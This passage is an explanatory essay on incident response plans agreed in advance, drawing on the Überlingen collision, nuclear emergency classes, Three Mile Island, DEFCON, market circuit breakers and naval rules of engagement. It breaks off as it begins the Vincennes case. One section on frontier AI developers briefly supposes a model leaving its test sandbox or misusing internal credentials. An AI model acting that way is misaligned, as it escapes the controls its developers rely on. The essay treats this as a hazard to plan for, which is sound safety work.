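# Incident response plans agreed in advance, in high-reliability organisations and at AI developers

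## What is a pre-committed response plan, and why decide in advance?

A pre-committed response plan sets out what an organisation has decided, before an emergency, about what will trigger a response, who may start it and what people will then do. Navies, nuclear plants, airlines and stock exchanges keep such plans, and in recent years the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence have begun to write their own.

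A mid-air collision over southern Germany shows why such plans are needed and one way they go wrong. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Each carried TCAS, a device that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, when it detects a risk of collision, issues a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The first warning sounded in both cockpits 50 seconds before impact, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Seven seconds later the only controller at work in Zurich, who was moving between two radar screens ten feet apart, ordered the Tupolev to descend. After another seven seconds, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain began his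 descent about two seconds later, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

Neither crew had time to work out which of two contradictory instructions to trust. Someone had to decide that in advance, and the two operators had decided differently. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing operator's manual followed American guidance that crews should obey TCAS. BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS among the systemic causes.

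### The parts of a plan

TCAS and the procedures around it form a pre-committed response plan small enough to examine part by part. The thresholds and actions in the table come from the FAA case study. The rule for ending the response is in the FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022), and the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) includes a sample training programme for airlines.

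| Part | Meaning | In airborne collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An observable condition that starts the response | The computed time to closest approach drops below a set number of seconds |
| Tier | One level on a ladder of severity, with its own actions | Above 20,000 feet, 48 seconds brings a "traffic" warning and 35 seconds brings an instruction to climb or descend |
| Action | What people do at that tier | At the warning, look for the other aircraft and get ready; at the instruction, reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds |
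| Authority | Who may act | The flight crew, without a controller's clearance |
| Rehearsal | Practice before the event | Training on the ground and in flight |
| Standing down | The condition that ends the response | At the message "clear of conflict", the crew returns to the controller's clearance |

A trigger has to be something that a person or an instrument can check, such as "less than 35 seconds to closest approach". "A dangerous situation" is too vague, because people will argue about whether they are in one. Dividing the plan into tiers allows a mild response when the sign is doubtful. For example, crews should not manoeuvre at the "traffic" warning, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the other aircraft might turn the same way.

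Where the technology permits, the action should bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can be left alone without causing further harm. A conveyor belt is in a safe state when stopped, but an airliner in flight has no safe state, so its planned action is a manoeuvre. The permission in the fourth row is an example of pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to act in stated conditions without asking a superior. People can rehearse the plan in a drill, where they carry it out, or in a tabletop exercise, where they only talk it through. The rule for standing down is easy to forget when writing a plan, but without it people either stay in emergency mode too long or drift back to normal work without anyone deciding that the emergency is over.

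At Überlingen the devices detected the danger and gave compatible instructions. The defect was in the two crews' manuals, which differed on whose instructions had authority.

### The time condition

Whether a response can succeed at all depends on a simple inequality:

*detection time + decision time + execution time < time to serious harm*

The time available to respond to a fault starts running when the fault begins, which may be well before anyone notices it. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* counts this time from the initiating event until the action would no longer help, and divides the response into three parts that must fit within it: waiting for a cue, diagnosis, and the physical work.

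In a hypothetical chemical plant, a cooling fault causes the pressure in a tank to rise, and the tank will burst after 30 minutes unless the operator opens the relief valve. The alarm sounds 5 minutes after the fault, and opening the valve takes 5 minutes. Without a plan, the operator phones a supervisor, who phones the plant manager, who wants an engineer's opinion before throwing away a batch of product. Deciding this way takes 40 minutes, so the valve would not be open until 50 minutes after the fault, which is 20 minutes too late. If the company has agreed beforehand that the operator opens the valve when the alarm sounds, the decision takes 1 minute and the valve is open 11 minutes after the fault.

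A pre-committed plan mainly shortens the time it takes to decide, and does little to speed up detection or execution. If a valve takes 35 minutes to open, the company needs a faster valve. Practice can speed up execution somewhat, and a well-chosen trigger can bring detection forward, but the equipment soon limits both.

The sum should also be comfortably smaller than the time to harm. NUREG-1852, a 2007 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on what plant staff must do by hand during a fire, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that a crew can finish it in time. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under varying conditions. The analyst has to allow for smoke, noise, faulty instruments and stress, and leave enough time for the crew to recover from a first mistake. By that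 standard, a 29-minute response to the 30-minute tank would be feasible but not reliable.

Designers can also do what procedures cannot and increase the time operators have to respond, for example by giving a tank thicker walls. According to GlobalSpec, the American nuclear standard ANS-58.8 gives designers criteria for checking that a plant's design leaves operators enough time, judged against response times with an empirical basis.

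The Boeing's crew met the condition on their side. They had 36 seconds between the instruction and the impact. By BFU's figures, they took about 2 seconds to begin responding and another 12 to reach the required rate of descent. That was slower than the five seconds the designers had assumed, but still well inside the limit. It did not save them, because the other crew was following a different plan.

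### Reasons for deciding early, and their price

Speed alone would justify a plan only where minutes count, but there are also reasons to distrust decisions that people make during an emergency, even when they have a little time.

One reason to decide in advance is that people reason worse under stress. The NRC lists stress and time pressure among the factors that can make a real response slower than a demonstration, though this is an engineering allowance and does not quantify the effect. The German investigators argued more from the shortage of time, since a crew that stops to consult the controller or check other instruments may use up the time in which it could still have moved. Planners working in advance have time to read, ask questions and compare options. But their plan takes discretion away from the pilot, who may see something they did not foresee. Aviation authorities have left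 crews some discretion. The 2024 FAA circular does not change the crew's responsibility and authority for a safe flight, and it warns that the device does not ensure separation in every case. Yet guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body, adds that a crew which ignores an instruction "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

Incentives in the moment are a separate problem, because whoever stops an activity usually bears the consequences. The operator who opens the valve has visibly ruined a batch, and nobody can point to the explosion he prevented. The same guidance lists clearance rules and fear of later scrutiny by the regulator among the reasons flight crews are slow to obey the device. When a company decides in advance when to stop, it does so while no batch is at stake, and the company is responsible for the choice. The drawback is false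 alarms. People who lose little by stopping will sometimes stop unnecessarily, and others bear the consequences. In the air, an exaggerated response can disturb other traffic and set off further instructions, according to the FAA bulletin. Part of the remedy has been to improve the trigger. The FAA describes a newer version of the device, ACAS Xa, that aims to lower the risk of collision while issuing fewer unwanted instructions.

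Subordinates also act sooner when they know that their superiors will back them. The best-known example comes from the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, which Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) after long stays aboard. Events on deck move too fast for appeals up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority, and the obligation, to suspend flight operations at once when circumstances call for it. Officers may later review and criticise the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The evidence is what observers saw and heard on ships, without a comparable deck where mistaken stops brought punishment, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement.

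Such cover has its own drawback, because it also protects people who follow a plan that does not fit the situation. The investigators found that both crews had followed their own operators' procedures, including the Tupolev's crew, whose procedure led into the collision. Plans also outlive their purpose. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, retells an apocryphal story about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could say why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was standing as if to hold the horses, which the crew no longer used.

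### High-reliability organisations

The carrier study is part of research that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. The first researchers were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines, Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organisations. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. The group studied how some organisations that seemed bound to fail had not done so, whereas most research on dangerous technology started from disasters. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run hazardous technology under time pressure with very few serious accidents.

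Researchers on high-reliability organisations chose to study the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. At the utility, they first studied how the electricity grid was run and only later the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, according to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011). Three senior researchers followed two carriers over three years. They went to sea for five to ten days at a time and split up between the deck, the bridge and the tower.

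The label "high-reliability organisation" has a narrower meaning than its later popularity suggests. Under the criteria that Roberts reproduces from Rochlin, the organisation must stay safe to be allowed to keep operating, must also perform at a high level, and cannot easily trade one for the other. It also cannot learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error might leave no chance to try again, so planning ahead matters most in this situation.

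Rochlin and colleagues found that written procedures on a carrier record past errors and mark what not to do, but give little help with running the whole ship well. Knowledge of how to do that survives through long-serving petty officers and constant retraining, even though almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation before deployment by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risk to people and equipment. Rochlin and colleagues also reported redundant checks, many parallel channels of communication, and authority that shifts in emergencies from rank to expertise.

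Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field pick organisations they already believe to be reliable. Without unreliable ones for comparison, nobody can tell which habits produced the good record and which merely accompanied it. Sociologists also still disagree about whether such reliability can last at all. Bourrier reports that the field's founders wanted to understand these organisations and had no wish to issue recommendations. The carriers do show that a steep military hierarchy can let its most junior members halt operations and still launch and land aircraft at a rapid pace.

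### What a frontier developer does

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their work on a new model goes through several overlapping stages.

In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. The model first learns to predict text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers use the term "agent" for a model that works through a task step by step using tools.

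Staff and outside testers also run evaluations, which measure what the model can do and how it behaves, in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with restricted or no connection to the outside world. They may switch off the safeguards that customers would meet, to find the upper limit of a dangerous skill such as breaking into computers. Meanwhile, the company's employees often start using the model, mainly to write software and run experiments. The company then releases the model to the public, either through its own servers, where it can later withdraw access, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them.

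An emergency can happen before release, because the hazard arises when a model runs with tools, which it does from training onwards. A sandbox is software that people configure, and one wrong setting can leave a way out. An agent in internal use may hold passwords to the company's code and the machines it runs on. A misalignment incident, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by leaving its test environment, can therefore occur during training, testing or internal use. At these stages there are no customers to report problems, so the company has to detect them through its own monitoring. Because many copies of an agent can issue commands within seconds and through the night, serious harm may occur before executives can join a call. If a company has planned only for the release decision, its plan has no trigger for responding to these earlier incidents.

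## How does an alarm become an action in nuclear plants, armed forces and markets?

A plan can have a trigger for an incident only if someone has worked out beforehand what signs that incident will produce. Operators of American nuclear plants have done this for a long list of conditions, from a leaking pipe to an armed attack. Their method comes from *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), guidance written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. The regulator, the NRC, accepted this guidance in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Review and Endorsement of NEI 99-01, Revision 6* (2013).

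### Four classes of nuclear emergency

Every operating US nuclear plant sorts emergencies into four classes. The actions in the table come from the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, and the barriers and doses from the institute's guidance. The three barriers that keep radioactive material in are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling circuit and the containment building. The "guide dose" is the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency advises authorities to protect the public, for example by evacuation.

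| Class | Barriers | Possible dose at or beyond the site boundary | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | All three hold, but safety may be slipping | No release that needs a response outside the plant | Operators get ready and handle information systematically |
| Alert | One lost or potentially lost | Over 1% of the guide dose | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities receive current information |
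| Site Area Emergency | Two lost or potentially lost | Over 10% of the guide dose | Staff open the emergency centres, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation go to their posts |
| General Emergency | Two lost, and the third lost or potentially lost | Over the guide dose | Authorities begin the protective actions they have already planned for the public |

The barrier and dose columns are aids for training and briefing, and the NRC has not endorsed them as definitions. But they show that a crew can count failed barriers without knowing why they failed, and can declare the top emergency class before any radiation escapes.

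People could still disagree about which class an event belongs in, so each plant also writes emergency action levels. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* defines these as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for putting the plant in a class. For example, if reactor coolant leaks to somewhere outside the containment at more than 25 gallons a minute for 15 minutes or longer, the plant declares an Unusual Event. The institute chose leak rates that normal control-room instruments can usually show, because smaller leaks typically take slow calculations to detect. If a plant meets several action levels at once, the highest class applies, and two Alerts do not add up to a Site Area Emergency.

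### Fifteen minutes to declare, fifteen to notify

The NRC requires a plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. The period starts when the indications become available to the operators, even if they overlook an alarm. If an action level depends on an analysis, such as that of a coolant sample, the period starts when the result is ready.

The Emergency Director classifies the event. In the first minutes the work falls to the control room, where the operators may have other critical tasks and little help. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore suggests a wallboard with everything needed for a correct classification, and reminders in the operating procedures so that nobody has to rely on memory under stress.

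After declaring an emergency, the plant typically has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. According to PRIA's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025), a summary on a policy-tracking website, this limit comes from an assumption that a release could begin within 30 minutes. A plant that used both periods in full would notify the authorities 30 minutes after the first indications, by which time such a release could already have begun.

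That is a reason to declare early. Under the guidance, a director who judges that the plant will soon cross a threshold should classify the event as if the plant had already crossed it.

### A loss of power, step by step

A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. Suppose a plant draws power from the grid and has two backup diesel generators. The times below are invented, but the thresholds come from the institute.

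At 02:00 a storm cuts the grid connection. Both diesel generators start, and the safety equipment keeps running. If the grid is still out at 02:15, the director declares an Unusual Event. The 15-minute wait filters out brief interruptions. It runs at the same time as the 15 minutes allowed for classification, so together they take 15 minutes, not 30. If the grid company phones at 02:05 to say that the line will be down all night, the director declares the event then instead of waiting until 02:15.

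At 03:00 one diesel generator fails. The other can carry the load, but one more failure would leave the safety equipment without mains power. If this lasts 15 minutes, the plant is in an Alert. The emergency class has gone up because the safety margin has shrunk, even though nothing has overheated.

The second diesel fails at 04:00, and by 04:15 the plant is in a Site Area Emergency. The institute set the emergency level this high because risk studies had shown that a long loss of all alternating current power contributes significantly to the frequency of core damage at many reactors.

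The last step depends on a forecast. Each plant has analysed how long it can cope without this power. If this plant can cope for four hours, the limit falls at 08:00. If the engineers conclude at 05:00 that neither the grid nor a diesel generator is likely to be back by then, the director declares a General Emergency at once, which gives the authorities three more hours to act. The institute requires a realistic estimate and says directors should not delay because of measures that will probably fail. The director must also declare a General Emergency if instrument readings show the core losing its cooling, whatever the forecast.

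A plant also goes straight to a General Emergency, the highest level, if it loses both alternating and direct current for 15 minutes. The institute added this rule after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Batteries supply the direct current that runs instruments and controls. Plants set the voltage threshold so that the batteries can still run this equipment for at least 15 minutes after the voltage falls below it.

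Nuclear plants also have rules for lowering or ending an emergency classification. When the condition behind an Unusual Event ends, the plant terminates the emergency. After an Alert, or a Site Area Emergency without lasting damage, it may move to a lower class or terminate the emergency. After a General Emergency, the guidance recommends that the plant terminate the emergency and enter a separate recovery phase rather than step down through the lower classes.

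Nuclear plants mostly declare emergencies at the lowest levels. In 2013, American plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts, and nothing higher, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

### Shutdown without a decision

Some actions cannot wait for even a well-prepared person to decide. When certain readings cross their limits, a reactor's protection system inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. This is called a trip or a scram, and it requires almost no decision time because the designers chose this response years earlier.

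Plants also have graded emergency classes for a failure of the automatic shutdown, or trip. If the trip does not shut the reactor down but an operator then does so from the control console, the plant declares an Unusual Event. It must declare one even if the danger passed before anyone could classify it, because the protection system has shown a fault. If the attempts at the console fail, the plant declares an Alert, even if someone later shuts the reactor down by opening breakers elsewhere in the plant. If every manual attempt fails and cooling is threatened, it declares a Site Area Emergency.

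After a trip, the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, and people and pumps have to remove that heat to bring the reactor to a fully safe state.

### Three Mile Island and the switch to symptoms

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and within seconds the automatic shutdown system dropped the control rods. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators believed it had closed because the indicator light on the control panel showed the electrical signal sent to the valve, not its actual position.

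The operators also had two readings that seemed to conflict. Pressure in the cooling circuit was falling because the circuit was losing water. But the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure, because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing it up. Their training had stressed the danger of filling that tank completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

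At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, emergency procedures in nuclear plants were mostly event-based. There was one for a pipe break, another for a loss of feedwater, and so on, so operators had to identify the event before they knew which procedure to follow. This works when one familiar thing goes wrong. At Three Mile Island, several things had gone wrong together, the control panel was misleading, and the crew diagnosed the wrong problem.

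The NRC afterwards had plants rewrite these procedures, and in its 1982 guidelines it asked for instructions that operators could follow without first identifying the event. Such symptom-based procedures start from the instrument readings. In Westinghouse-designed reactors, the crew repeatedly checks a fixed set of safety functions in order of priority, beginning with whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling. For each function, the crew follows a branching chart from a few readings to a colour, and red means going straight to a procedure for restoring that function. One such reading, in an example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, is 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit where the coolant leaves the core. At that temperature the crew has to restore cooling, whether the cause is a broken pipe, a stuck valve or an unforeseen fault.

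When the cause is unknown, this lets operators act before diagnosing it, which is the slowest and least reliable part of the decision. It also limits the damage from a wrong guess. If the crew at Three Mile Island had compared temperature with pressure, they would have had evidence that the water was close to boiling, and a reason to keep the emergency supply running, even without knowing which valve was at fault. Operators still have to diagnose the fault afterwards, because someone must eventually close the valve.

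Symptoms can also mislead. The operators who cut back the water were responding to a symptom, the level in one tank. The procedures therefore have to combine several readings and treat the loss of those readings as a warning too. Under the institute's scheme, if control room staff cannot read one or more key values for 15 minutes, the plant is in an Unusual Event, or in an Alert if the reactor is going through a major disturbance at the time.

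The accident also changed planning outside the control room. In June 1979 the NRC began formally reconsidering emergency planning, which led to new rules in 1980.

### Alert levels in the armed forces

A nuclear plant's crew can see on a panel when a trigger has been met. Military commanders usually have to act on intelligence about what an enemy might do, so their alert systems set the actions to take much more firmly than the conditions that trigger them.

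The best known military alert system is DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition. It runs from 5, normal peacetime readiness, to 1, the highest. Each command has its own largely classified list of measures for each level. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, pass on a new level, bomber crews, missile crews and ships begin different tasks at the same moment, and nobody has to draft separate orders. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2 while most other forces stayed at 3. In those weeks it kept armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock and spread its medium bombers over many more airfields. An alert level does not by itself permit anyone to fire, because the rules of engagement govern that.

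Bases also have a system for terrorism and similar threats, the force protection conditions, which run from Normal through Alpha, Bravo and Charlie to Delta. Alpha applies when there is a general threat with no known specifics, and Delta when an attack has happened or is imminent. Each level adds measures to those already in force, such as more identity checks, vehicle searches and closed gates. In May 2015 the head of US Northern Command moved bases across the United States to Bravo because of concern about attacks inspired by Islamic State, and each base then followed its own list of Bravo measures.

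A regional commander sets the minimum security level for his area. The commander of a single base may set a higher level on his own judgement but may not go below the minimum. This lets the person closest to a threat act at once, but stops him from relaxing security below that minimum just because the extra checks are a nuisance.

Lowering the level also takes an order. A base can keep up Alpha indefinitely, but Charlie causes hardship if it lasts, and guards who search every car for months become tired and careless. Yet whoever lowers the level will look foolish if an attack follows. Different commands can return to normal at different times, as they did after senior officials put US forces on DEFCON 3 during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean stood down only in mid-November.

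The officials who decided on the 1973 alert met at night while President Nixon slept, and they meant it partly as a signal to the Soviet Union. No instrument reading had triggered it. Leaving the trigger to judgement lets the system respond to threats that no planner has listed, but afterwards nobody can check whether officials should have raised the alert level, or raised it sooner.

### Circuit breakers in the stock market

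American stock exchanges, by contrast, leave almost nothing to judgement. Under rules such as the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.12, computers compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the thresholds for the next day are as follows.

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
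| 13% | 5,220 | The same again |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

The halts cover every US stock exchange, so sellers cannot move to another one. The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each occur only once a day. The cut-off is at 3:25 because the market closes at 4:00, and a later halt would leave little time for an orderly close.

The exchanges introduced the first market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, with thresholds set in points of the Dow Jones index. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage of the index. The breakers first went off in October 1997, closing the market early after a fall of about 7 per cent. The exchanges then switched to percentages, with a first threshold of 10 per cent. That was too high to trigger a market-wide halt in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and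 recovered within minutes. The present thresholds date from 2013.

These halts went untested until March 2020, when the index hit the 7 per cent threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March as the pandemic spread. On the 16th it did so within about a second of the opening. Each time, trading stopped and resumed after 15 minutes, as planned. Prices still fell, and the index ended the day down 9.5 per cent on 12 March and 12 per cent on 16 March. Exchanges design halts to give people time to read the news, find cash and place orders, so that a fall reflects what investors think and not a temporary shortage of buyers. Halts are not meant to hold prices up. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though some of its members were assessing their own rules.

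Economists have long objected that a trigger for halting trading can help cause the fall it is meant to contain, which they call the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 5 per cent and a fund has to sell shares today. If trading stops at 7 per cent, the fund may be unable to sell later, so it sells now. Others do the same, and their sales push the index down to the threshold.

In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5 per cent and closure for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market hit the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening, and it hit the second only a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the scheme after four days of trading. Because the two thresholds were so close, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the market closed. The case does not establish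 how strong this effect was, since prices on a day of panic would have gone on falling anyway, and the four American halts have the same limitation. The Chinese case does support leaving a wide gap between tiers when the people affected can see the trigger coming and profit from acting first.

### The tests of a good trigger

Making a trigger observable takes work. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells plants to pick values within the instrument's calibrated range and to avoid "off-scale high" as a threshold, because a broken instrument can give the same reading. Operators should confirm that an indication is genuine, but quickly enough to declare an emergency on time. No list of triggers is complete, so the scheme also lets the Emergency Director use judgement to declare any emergency class whose general definition fits the situation.

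Somebody also has to be responsible for deciding when to act, because otherwise everyone can see the reading and assume that somebody else is dealing with it. At a nuclear plant this is the Emergency Director, and on a military base it is the commander. The exchanges made the decision in advance when they adopted their rule, and a computer applies it.

The trigger must lead to a particular action, even a modest one, because a threshold that leads only to a discussion saves no decision time. An Unusual Event does little more than ready the operators and start the flow of information, but this leaves them better prepared if an Alert follows.

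Any threshold will sometimes trigger action too early or too late, so whoever sets it has to choose which error to prefer. The nuclear scheme leans towards declaring too early. For instance, if a radioactive release is under way and nobody knows when it began, the director assumes that it has already lasted long enough to meet the threshold. Declaring too early does little harm at the lower tiers, and neither does a needless 15-minute halt in trading, but a needless evacuation can kill people, especially the old and the sick. In 2025 the NRC agreed to consider a petition from Thomas McKenna, who wants its rules to ensure that protective actions in a General Emergency will probably do more good than harm. In one of his scenarios, by PRIA's account, prolonged displacement causes 12 times as many deaths among the public as radiation would. The estimates are McKenna's own, but the NRC acknowledges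 studies in which long displacement raised mortality among vulnerable people. It will also review whether the 15-minute notification is still appropriate.

The rules may change soon. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which puts more weight on what a plant can demonstrably do and less on prescribed arrangements. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials were aiming to have the wider overhaul of the NRC's rules ready by 23 November.

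## Who may act without asking first?

The person nearest to an alarm is often junior, and the person with the authority to decide may be asleep, in a meeting or on another ship. La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley found that high-reliability organisations respond by changing who decides as conditions change. Decisions follow rank in routine work, but in busy periods and emergencies, according to Roberts, they move to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their position. Managers keep watch and step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

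La Porte and Paula Consolini's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991) also distinguishes busy periods from emergencies. In busy periods, skilled people of any rank adjust to one another as they go, while in an emergency people take up duties that the organisation has assigned and rehearsed beforehand, so nobody has to work out who the expert is. This preparation includes delegating authority in advance.

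### The flight deck

A staff officer on an aircraft carrier suggested to Rochlin and colleagues that these patterns overlay the formal hierarchy. Many officers change roles several times a day. They plan the next day's flying by arguing with other units, in person and by telephone. A superior gives a direct order to settle the matter only when they deadlock, which is rare.

The extreme case is the rule that lets even the most junior sailor suspend flight operations without fear of punishment for a mistaken halt. The rule does not let the sailor order a launch, and flying can resume once officers have looked into the problem. A needless halt still uses up fuel in aircraft waiting to land.

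The sailor also has to recognise when something is wrong. Before each landing, separate teams set the four engines that control the braking cables, according to the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening to the settings, and experienced ones react almost at once to anything unusual. Rochlin's team was aboard USS Enterprise in April 1987 when the ship recorded its 250,000th such landing. The engines had by then been set about a million times, and the ship had no record of a setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. This record reflects the whole system of cross-checks, so it does not show how much the right to call a halt contributed.

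Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes the captain of another carrier as saying, "Every person can save the boat." People with such authority do not always use it. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship off Hawaii, killing nine people on the ship. APSF (2003), an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, pointed out that the sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain, although their job descriptions required it. Roberts thought a rule like the flight deck's would also help on a ship's navigation bridge, where work is more formal.

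### Rules of engagement

Unlike a mistaken halt, which causes a delay, a missile strike cannot be undone. Armed forces still have to let commanders fire without asking first, because an attacker may leave them only minutes to respond. Rules of engagement set out when commanders may do so.

The table draws on the US standing rules of engagement of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with classified parts removed.

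| Decision | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Defend one's own unit, and other US forces nearby | The unit's commander, always |
| Judge that an attack is imminent | Anyone, at any level |
| Limit how individuals in a unit defend themselves | The unit's commander |
| Restrict the approved rules further | Commanders at all levels, who must notify the Secretary of Defense |
| Defend designated foreign forces or civilians | Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise it |
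| Declare a force hostile, so that troops may attack it on sight | A designated higher authority |
| Stop and search ships in an interception operation | Within the department, only the Secretary of Defense may approve it |

Unit self-defence is an obligation as well as a right, and is triggered by a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or people it has chosen to protect, including force that directly obstructs the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and whoever judges whether force is imminent has to weigh all the facts known at the time.

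If time permits, the commander should warn the other side and let it withdraw. He may use more intense force than the attacker, but no more than a decisive response requires. In operations abroad, he may use any lawful weapon that his superiors have not restricted. But for most military work inside the United States, weapons and tactics that are not on the approved list need the Secretary's consent.

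Hostile intent is a weak trigger for using force. The drafters gave examples of behaviour that might reveal it, but warned that no list would settle every case. Gary Corn, an Army lawyer, makes a more basic objection in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*. He argues that the self-defence rules keep Cold War ideas that fit poorly with the legal basis on which individuals and small units may use force.

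### USS Stark waits

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. The rules in force there gave her captain the right and responsibility to protect his ship, and included the statement that American forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack". They also required ships to ask potentially hostile aircraft to identify themselves. These details, and the times below, come from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released in redacted form under the Freedom of Information Act.

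At about 8:15 p.m. the captain told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's combat centre, to closely watch an Iraqi fighter heading south. The captain later went to his cabin. At 9:03 the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, five miles outside the nominal range of the Exocet missiles it could carry. When a petty officer asked for permission to send the standard radio warning, the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait."

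Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat centre noticed. The fighter fired its first missile at about 9:07. The tactical action officer then saw the change of course and had someone call the captain, who didn't answer in his cabin and wasn't on the bridge. An ensign went to take over the weapons console and had to ask the executive officer, the ship's second in command, to get out of the chair. The first warning went out at about 9:08. Both missiles hit within the next minute or so, killing 37 sailors. Stark had not fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

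Stark's officers had all the authority they needed. The executive officer had written authority to direct or relieve the tactical action officer in an emergency, but he had come in to discuss administrative business and did not ask what was happening. Two people assigned to the weapons and radar consoles were away from them. The captain believed he had set one state of readiness, while his watch officers thought another was in force.

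The crew had also misjudged the pilot, expecting the fighter to pass by as others had. No Iranian or Iraqi forces had yet attacked an American warship, and Iraq was practically an ally, as the U.S. Naval Institute points out. Yet the staff briefing had warned of indiscriminate attacks, and a radio warning took little effort and did not commit the ship to any further action. When the petty officer asked permission to send one, he gave his superior a chance to refuse a step that the rules already called for.

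Sharp concluded that the Stark's combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The captain and the weapons officer accepted responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed* reported that the Navy severely reprimanded both and let them leave the service instead of facing a court-martial.

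### USS Vincennes fires

After the attack on Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

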